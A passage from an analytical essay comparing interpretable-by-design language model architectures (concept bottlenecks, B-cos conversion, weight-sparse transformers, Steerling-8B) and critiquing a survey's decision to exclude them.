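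It's also unclear what the comparison system was. The main text describes a combination of Text Bottleneck Models and C3M that Sun and colleagues built, but the appendix describes a baseline of randomly chosen texts. If the appendix is right, the result shows only that CB-LLM's best units did better than chance, and doesn't compare them with the earlier methods. On film reviews the two systems tied at 3.47.

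### CB-LLM as a text generator

Generating text through a bottleneck is much harder than classifying text through one. Suppose a model has four concept units, for world, sport, business and technology news. These units carry enough information to favour words that suit a sports report, but not enough to choose between "goal", "the" and "Tuesday". Sun and colleagues therefore add a second layer of unnamed units alongside the concept layer. The final layer uses both to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary.

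The unnamed units let information bypass the bottleneck. They receive the same hidden state as the concept units, so they can also carry information about the topic. The final layer may then use them instead of the concept units. The "sport" unit would still become active whenever the model wrote about sport, but switching it on or off would have very little effect on the output.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues use adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn opposing tasks. A small classifier learns to guess the concept from the unnamed units, while the unnamed layer learns to make those guesses as uncertain as possible. If the classifier gives concept $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the unnamed layer learns to minimise

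$$\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With four topics, a confident guess of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gives a value of about −0.17. Equal probabilities of 0.25 give the lowest possible value, about −1.39, so training pushes the classifier's guesses towards them. Developers discard the classifier after training. The method removes only the information that such a simple classifier can find, so some information about the topic might remain in a more complicated form.

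Sun and colleagues tested whether the concept units controlled the text by setting one unit to 100 and the others to zero. The model then wrote 100 tokens without a prompt, and a separate classifier judged whether the text matched the chosen concept. They call the success rate steerability. These are the results with Llama-3-8B as the underlying model:

| Dataset | Concepts | Steerability without adversarial training | Steerability with it |
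|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% |
| News articles | 4 | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 21% | 76% |

Sun and colleagues say that without the adversarial training, steerability is close to that of random generation. That fits the film reviews, where guessing would give about 50%, but it understates steerability on the encyclopedia entries, where guessing would give about 7%. The large gains are still good evidence that the model had been bypassing the concept layer through the unnamed units, and that the training reduced this.

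They also built a chatbot with four concept units, two for recognising harmless and harmful requests and two for producing harmless and toxic replies. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly and followed changes to the reply units 91% of the time. The chatbot is close to the earlier hypothetical model with a unit named "harmful purpose", except that its replies also depend on unnamed units. Anyone who can set the units can make the chatbot write toxic replies as well as harmless ones.

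### Did the generator lose anything?

Sun and colleagues write that the text generator matches the performance of ordinary models. They measured the quality of its text by perplexity, which reflects how predictable the text is to another language model, in this case the original Llama-3-8B. If that model gives the $t$-th of $T$ tokens a probability of $p_t$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

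Lower perplexity means more predictable text. On Yelp reviews, CB-LLM had a perplexity of 13.03, compared with 6.62 for a Llama-3-8B trained on the same reviews in the ordinary way. A typical token therefore had a probability of about 8% in CB-LLM's text and 15% in the ordinary model's.

| Dataset | Ordinary Llama-3-8B | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.70 | 116.22 | 59.19 |
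| Yelp reviews | 6.62 | 13.03 | 12.39 |
| News articles | 12.52 | 18.25 | 17.93 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 41.50 | 37.59 | 35.13 |

Sun and colleagues argue that small differences in perplexity don't matter, because text that isn't fluent can quickly reach around 500. This is a reasonable defence of the text's grammar, but it doesn't justify saying that the method has no drawbacks. They repeated the comparison with two other underlying models, and across all three, CB-LLM had the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 cases. The adversarial training seems to explain little of the difference on Yelp, where perplexity was already 12.39 without it.

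Perplexity is also a weak measure of quality, because dull or repetitive text can be highly predictable. The experiments don't show whether the rebuilt models could answer questions, write software or follow long instructions as well as the originals.

The small number of concepts limits the claim further. Sun and colleagues used the datasets' own labels as concepts in these experiments, which gave between 2 and 14, whereas Madsen and colleagues' library has 33,732. A reader of a generated Yelp review can tell that the "positive" unit was active, but not why the model wrote about sushi instead of tacos, because that choice depended on the unnamed units. The experiments therefore show that a few named units can control a broad property of the text, while most of the computation that chooses the words remains unexplained.

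### How much the three methods change a model

Lee and colleagues exclude all three methods because of "major architectural changes", but the methods alter a language model to very different degrees.

| Method | Change to the language model | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Models | None | A question to GPT-4 for every concept in every text |
| C3M | An added concept layer and further training | Concept labels from people and ChatGPT |
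| CB-LLM, classifier | An added concept layer and further training | Automatic concept scores |
| CB-LLM, generator | A concept layer and an unnamed layer before a new final layer, and further training | Concept labels or scores, and adversarial training |

CB-LLM starts from an existing model and keeps most of its architecture. On Yelp reviews, training the classifier took 8.97 hours, almost the same as ordinary training. Scoring the concepts took another 1.6 hours. The relative difference was larger on smaller datasets. CB-LLM took two hours instead of 1.4 on news articles, and about six minutes instead of two on film reviews. Sun and colleagues report that the text generator also takes roughly as long to train as an ordinary model.

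Training time is only one factor in whether such methods are practical. To use CB-LLM, developers also need access to the model's weights, a suitable list of concepts and a way to check the units' names.

### Gated Concept Adapters

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small modules to several layers of a language model instead of one layer near the end. Each module turns its layer's hidden states into concept scores, and the system makes its final prediction only from those scores. The original hidden states still pass from layer to layer, so the modules restrict only what the final prediction can use.

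The concepts have no names during training. Afterwards, two language models suggest names based on the words and texts that activate each unit, and a third chooses between these names. This method needs no list of concepts in advance, but it brings back the problem of naming features after training.

The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the task. On news articles, the system was right 94.4% of the time and an ordinary model 94.8%. Ranjbar and colleagues also ran CB-LLM and got 94.5%, the same as Sun and colleagues had reported. CB-LLM's units were tied more closely to single topics than those in Ranjbar and colleagues' system, with a score of 0.82 against 0.51. One would expect this, because ChatGPT lists CB-LLM's concepts topic by topic and a correction then uses the topic labels.

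Recognising 28 emotions in short comments was harder. Training the language model and concept modules together lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.46 on a measure that weights every emotion equally and has a maximum of 1. The drop was largest for rare emotions. When Ranjbar and colleagues trained the language model on the task first, then added the concept modules without changing the model further, the score was 0.51. Adding concepts to a finished model may therefore reduce performance less than training everything together.

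They also tested a model from the Qwen family on filling in a missing verb. The model could predict any token in its vocabulary, but every prediction had to pass through 768 concept units, without an additional unnamed layer.

| Result | Ordinary training | Through concept units |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verb ranked first | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct verb among the top five | 81.0% | 75.7% |
| Auxiliary verbs, such as "been", ranked first | 64.3% | 65.6% |
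| Other verbs ranked first | 43.4% | 38.8% |

The concept units seem to have preserved grammar better than exact meaning. In "we do not want to ___ hateful", the missing word was "sound", but the model's first guesses were "be", "feel" and "have". This experiment tests more directly than CB-LLM's what happens when every word has to pass through concept units. The loss was modest for one word but could build up over a long answer. Ranjbar and colleagues stress that they did not test open-ended generation.

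The predictions depended on the units. On the emotion task, removing the ten units that most supported an emotion lowered that emotion's probability by 0.28 on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.001. The names were less reliable. When a language model checked 300 of them against the texts that activated the units, it fully accepted only 65%. One unit was named "politics" although most of its evidence came from sports reports, with words such as "knee" and "Champions League".

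### Do named concepts help people?

None of these results shows that people make better decisions when they can see a model's concepts. Bogani and colleagues tested this in two studies with 705 participants. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, helped by a model that used concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species, using visible features such as a striped chest.

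Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change the concepts and see how the answer changed.

| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
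| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people did better with concepts than with no support, but their overall advantage over people who saw only the answer was too small to rule out chance. Accepting every answer from the model would have given 80% accuracy, and people who saw concepts did only slightly better than that. On emails, concepts helped most clearly when the model was wrong. People who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right about 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

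About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. The others scored 86% on sparrows, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt this fully explains the result, because excluding the inactive participants made no difference in the email task. They think concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. For example, a striped chest is easier to check than an email's "operational tone".

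Using the concepts may also have reduced people's trust in the model. Both studies asked participants whether the system could do better than a novice, and those who changed concepts gave lower ratings than those who saw only the answer. The system did do better, scoring 80%, which was higher than the scores of people working without help. Seeing the model get a concept wrong may have made participants doubt its answers more than they should have.

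## Do architectural changes hinder practical use?

Lee and colleagues don't say what makes an architectural change "major". The three works they cite do little to clarify this, because Text Bottleneck Models leave the language model untouched and C3M adds only one small layer. Their survey also includes many methods that alter a model, such as steering (adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs), pruning components linked to unsafe output, changing weights to make a model safer, and training a model further so that it writes out its reasoning about safety.

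Practicality alone doesn't explain the choice either. Lee and colleagues include Data Shapley, which estimates each training example's contribution by approximating the effect of removing it, but they say researchers have so far used it only on smaller models. They also acknowledge that outsiders can rarely see the training data such methods need. These obstacles seem at least as serious as having to add a layer.

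### Where the line falls

Three other designs help show what "major" might mean. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converts an existing model by replacing its linear calculations with ones that are easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from the start with a layer of named concepts.

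The table compares Lee and colleagues' exclusion with the test for intrinsic methods that Gao and colleagues propose in their 2026 survey. The test is whether the interpretable part lies on the path that computes the output.

| Method | What changes in the model | Interpretable part on the path? | Within Lee and colleagues' scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | No, unless someone feeds its reconstruction back into the model | Yes |
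| Steering | Hidden states, while the model runs | Yes, if the added vector has a known meaning | Yes |
| Weight editing | The values of some weights | Yes, if someone knows what the edited weights do | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for self-explanation | The values of the weights | Sometimes, because written reasoning can affect the answer | Yes |
| Added concept layer | One new layer, and the values of the weights | Yes | No |
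| B-cos conversion | The calculation in every linear layer, and the values of the weights | Yes | Unclear |
| Weight-sparse training | A new model with very few connections | Yes | Unclear, but probably not |
| Pretraining with concepts | A new model with a concept module | Yes, alongside an unexplained remainder | No |

The path test is clearer than the word "major", but it doesn't separate the methods perfectly. Hidden states always lie on the path. If a researcher finds a direction in them that represents "harmful purpose", and steering along it changes the replies, an ordinary model has an interpretable part on its path. Gao and colleagues still class such interventions as post-hoc, so their distinction also depends on whether someone built the interpretable part in or found it afterwards. They count a design as intrinsic even if some information bypasses the concepts.

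"Major" could refer to how much of the design changes or to whether developers have to train a new model. B-cos conversion, for example, changes every linear layer but starts from an existing model. Steerling-8B's concept module holds only 4% of its parameters, but Guide Labs trained the whole model from scratch. If the concern is practical integration, whether developers have to train a new model matters more. By that standard, Lee and colleagues should have included the CB-LLM classifier, because it starts from an existing model.

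### The argument for leaving these methods out

Lee and colleagues give their reason in one clause, "as they hinder practical integration". A fuller version of the argument might be:

1. Most people who need to interpret a model have a finished model that they can't rebuild.
2. Building interpretability into a model makes it less capable or more expensive.
3. A method that developers can't integrate into their models can't make those models safer now.

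The first claim is true of most users. A hospital that pays for access to a chatbot can't add a concept layer to it, but it can't attach a probe either, because it can't see the hidden states. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. Developers and anyone who downloads a model with published weights have that access, and they can often train the model further as well. The first claim therefore counts against much of what Lee and colleagues include.

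Developers also replace their models frequently and adopt new architectures when they see a benefit. To save computing power, OpenAI changed how Astra passes tokens through its layers. In a mixture of experts, the design used in gpt-oss-120b, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised modules. Developers use this design mainly for efficiency. Gao and colleagues list it among intrinsic designs because the routing shows which modules took part, although a module needn't correspond to anything with a human name. Architectural changes can therefore be practical, but interpretability may be a weaker incentive than lower costs.

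### Converting a finished model

B-cos conversion shows that a finished model isn't always a fixed one. An ordinary linear unit multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant. Wang and colleagues remove the constant, rescale the weights to a length of one, written $\hat w$, and compute

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

The cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. For an input of [3, 4], a unit with weights [0.6, 0.8] is perfectly aligned and gives 5. A unit with weights [1, 0] has a cosine of 0.6. It would give 3 without the extra factor, but with $B = 1.5$ it gives only about 2.3. Training therefore favours weights that closely match patterns useful for the task. Because no constants remain, the calculation for a given input reduces to a weighted sum, in which the tokens' contributions add up to the model's score.

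Wang and colleagues converted BERT, a small language model, while training it to classify text. It lost about one percentage point of accuracy on news topics and on hate speech, and 4.2 points on film reviews. Extra general training after the conversion reduced the loss on film reviews to 2.3 points. Five annotators found the converted model's explanations easier to understand than those from three post-hoc methods, and they took at most about a ninth as long to compute.

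Conversion also made the model rely more on a misleading cue. In the test data, 49% of posts containing the word "black" were labelled toxic. The ordinary model classed 53% of these posts as toxic, the converted model 57%, and a version with $B = 2.5$ classed 74% as toxic. Wang and colleagues tested only models that classify text, so their results don't show how conversion would affect the performance of models that generate text.

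### Weight-sparse transformers

The best evidence that making models interpretable takes a lot of compute comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with few enough connections for a person to follow.

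They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 components and nine connections.

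A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with two brackets. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly use one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Lengthening the list also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability.

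This is a very good explanation because it revealed a mistake that nobody had looked for. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. Earlier, less encouraging research, cited by Räuker and colleagues in 2022, found that pruning did not make individual neurons easier to interpret, though pruning a trained network is different from training a sparse one.

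Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues say that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained only three circuits by hand, all chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

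Lee and colleagues' reason for excluding methods clearly applies here, but a model that nobody deploys may still help to explain one that people use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues took an ordinary model that was already trained and trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' hidden states at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from a model with four layers, but they are an exception to the claim that methods improve safety only if developers can integrate them.

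### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is the best evidence that a language model can be made interpretable without becoming much less useful, although Guide Labs builds such models and has an interest in the result. The model also falls outside Lee and colleagues' scope because it is a diffusion model rather than an autoregressive one, a difference unrelated to concepts. It fills in a block of 64 hidden positions over several steps, in any order, before moving to the next block.

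Its concept module comes after the last transformer layer and splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is a list of numbers that stands for one of over 33,000 named concepts, and $k_i$ is how active that concept is. The second sum does the same for about 100,000 concepts without names, which the model learns during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. The model then computes the score of each possible token by multiplying $h$ by that token's own list of weights, so the score splits in the same way. For the word "goal", with invented numbers, the split might be:

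| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| The concept "football" | 2.1 |
| Other named concepts | 0.4 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.8 |
| Residual | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.9 |

Removing "football" while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.1, which makes "goal" about eight times less likely relative to a word that the concept doesn't affect.

The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. They would add up even if the concepts were random lists of numbers, so whether the split means anything depends on how Guide Labs trained the model.

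Madsen and colleagues used an automatic system to label passages of the training text with concepts. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so they combine the model's estimates for the separate tokens. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activity of concept $c$ at token $t$, the estimate for the passage is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

With activities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the estimate is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. Training pushes the estimate towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. It also discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones, and randomly switches off parts of the residual so that the model depends on it less.

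In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the model's output a person could explain in words. In the "goal" example, concepts account for 88% of the score, but named concepts account for only 51%. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

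The split also explains only the last step. It might show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but ordinary transformer layers determine how active "football" is. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn of information leakage, since a concept named "sports" might carry hidden information about gender.

Steerling-8B's diffusion design also helps researchers trace an output to words in the prompt. The model was trained throughout on text with hidden tokens, so researchers can hide a word instead of deleting it and still give the model a kind of input it was trained on.

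### What the concept module costs

The module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows, because the list of concepts stays the same. The module makes up about 89% of a model with roughly ten million parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B, and it would make up less than 1% of the largest models.

To see whether the module harms performance, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without it. They then measured how quickly each type's prediction error, or loss, falls as computing power increases. They fitted a power law:

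$$L = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, and a more negative $\alpha$ means faster improvement. For autoregressive models, $\alpha$ was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the cuts are about 11% without it and 15% with it.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset. Their experiments show no sign of a penalty that grows with scale, but the offset is a difference in the exponents, not a fixed loss of ability. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with the module improve faster and eventually overtake those without it. Madsen and colleagues don't believe this. They think the large module holds back the smallest models, which makes the later improvement look steeper. The experiments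 therefore don't show precisely how much the module hinders a large model.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. But those models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the module. A direct test would compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that lacks the module.

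The module also has to be useful. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector to the hidden states | 1.07 | 0.97 |

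Adding the vector brought out the concept slightly more strongly than the prompt did, but made the text much worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active no matter how strongly the researchers steered, which they link to rarer concepts. They blamed the lack of steering during training and added steering to a later training stage.

How much less capable or more expensive interpretability makes a model therefore depends on the architectural change. The effect is large for weight-sparse transformers. It seems far smaller for a concept module, though a concept module also explains far less of the computation.

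### The case for building interpretability in

Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations of black-box models. A simple explanation that matched a complicated model on every input could replace the model, and one that doesn't match will sometimes be wrong, possibly without anyone knowing when. She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests. Her case is convincing for a loan model with a few inputs, but much less so for a chat assistant, because nobody has a short formula for writing essays.

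Madsen and colleagues make a related argument about language models. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, so there is no reason for its internal parts to match human concepts. Post-hoc methods look for such concepts after training, even though the model wasn't trained to learn them. This explains why these methods so often give doubtful results, but it doesn't show that they must fail. Researchers have changed models' behaviour by intervening on features they found after training, so some useful structure emerges even when training doesn't require it.

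In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that the need for interpretability has become more urgent because language models now take actions, some of them irreversible. Yang wants models to have "generative interpretability", which means that a model computes its output through intermediate checkpoints that have a human meaning, and changing a checkpoint changes what follows. In Yang's example, a model handling a customer's refund request has a checkpoint containing the amount, which the company can inspect and correct before the model finishes.

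Yang thinks that a single concept layer isn't enough, because it shows only one stage of a long computation. But making every part of the model readable would sacrifice most of its capacity to represent concepts. Language models represent far more concepts than their hidden states have numbers, which they couldn't do if each number had a single meaning. Several concept layers with ordinary neural computation between them would be a compromise.

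Yang also argues that post-hoc methods are themselves hard to integrate in practice. Sparse autoencoders need so many features that, in Yang's view, developers can't run them efficiently inside deployed models. Methods that need less computation, such as editing a model's weights, fix only one kind of behaviour at a time.

Parts of this argument go too far. Yang says that post-hoc methods reveal interpretable states only after the model has computed its output, but Obeso and colleagues built a hallucination probe that flags invented names while the model is still writing. A company could also block large refunds with ordinary software, without understanding the model.

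Yang proposes combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules, but the paper has no experiments. Yang acknowledges that most existing systems of this kind have a small neural part and each handle one narrow task. Building a symbolic system as broad as a language model would also be extremely difficult. People have worked on one such project, Cyc, since the 1980s.

### The case for post-hoc methods

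The main argument for post-hoc methods is that people already depend on models that nobody designed to be interpretable. If one of these models has a dangerous fault, a developer can't wait for a better architecture. Orgad and colleagues add that retraining a model is expensive and may introduce new faults, whereas a developer who knows which component causes the fault could change only that component. They cite a 2025 safety audit in which Anthropic examined the internal activations of one of its Claude models.

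But they also write that such targeted repairs are "not yet fully practical". People need to know a lot about a model's internals to use these methods, and many studies examine only the choice of a single token. Orgad and colleagues also cite AxBench, a set of tests in which the simpler methods of prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models more effectively than interpretability methods did. In Madsen and colleagues' steering experiment, a prompt likewise did better overall than the built-in concepts.

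Both kinds of method are therefore difficult to integrate in practice. This difficulty is a good reason to exclude weight-sparse transformers from a survey of what developers can use now, and a reasonable one to exclude any method that requires training a large model from scratch. It is a weak reason to exclude the three works Lee and colleagues cite, because none of them requires such training. Orgad and colleagues even list concept bottlenecks among the methods that let experts control a model directly.

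### Out of scope or not interpretation?

Lee and colleagues place these methods outside the scope of their survey, but they don't claim that the methods fail to interpret a model. A survey of nearly 70 works has to leave something out, and a team can limit its scope without a perfect principle for what to exclude.

Räuker and colleagues, whose definition Lee and colleagues cite, keep these two claims separate. They define interpretability methods broadly, then limit their survey to methods for studying a network's internal parts. They leave out several other approaches, including changing a model's inputs and combining networks with symbolic rules, but say these aren't less valuable for building safer AI. They do include intrinsic methods, such as training networks with sparse connections or separate modules, so the definition Lee and colleagues cite covers the kind of method that they themselves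 exclude.

The difference would matter if someone used Lee and colleagues' two sentences outside their survey. Suppose a regulator required companies to interpret their models and copied both the definition and the exclusion into the rule. A company that built a model with readable, well-tested concepts might then fail to comply, even though attaching a probe to an opaque model might be enough.

Lee and colleagues note that "notions of practicality can vary across stakeholders". For example, a hospital that wants a new system to sort medical records may find it easy to order one with a concept layer but impossible to trace a commercial chatbot's answers to training data it can't see.
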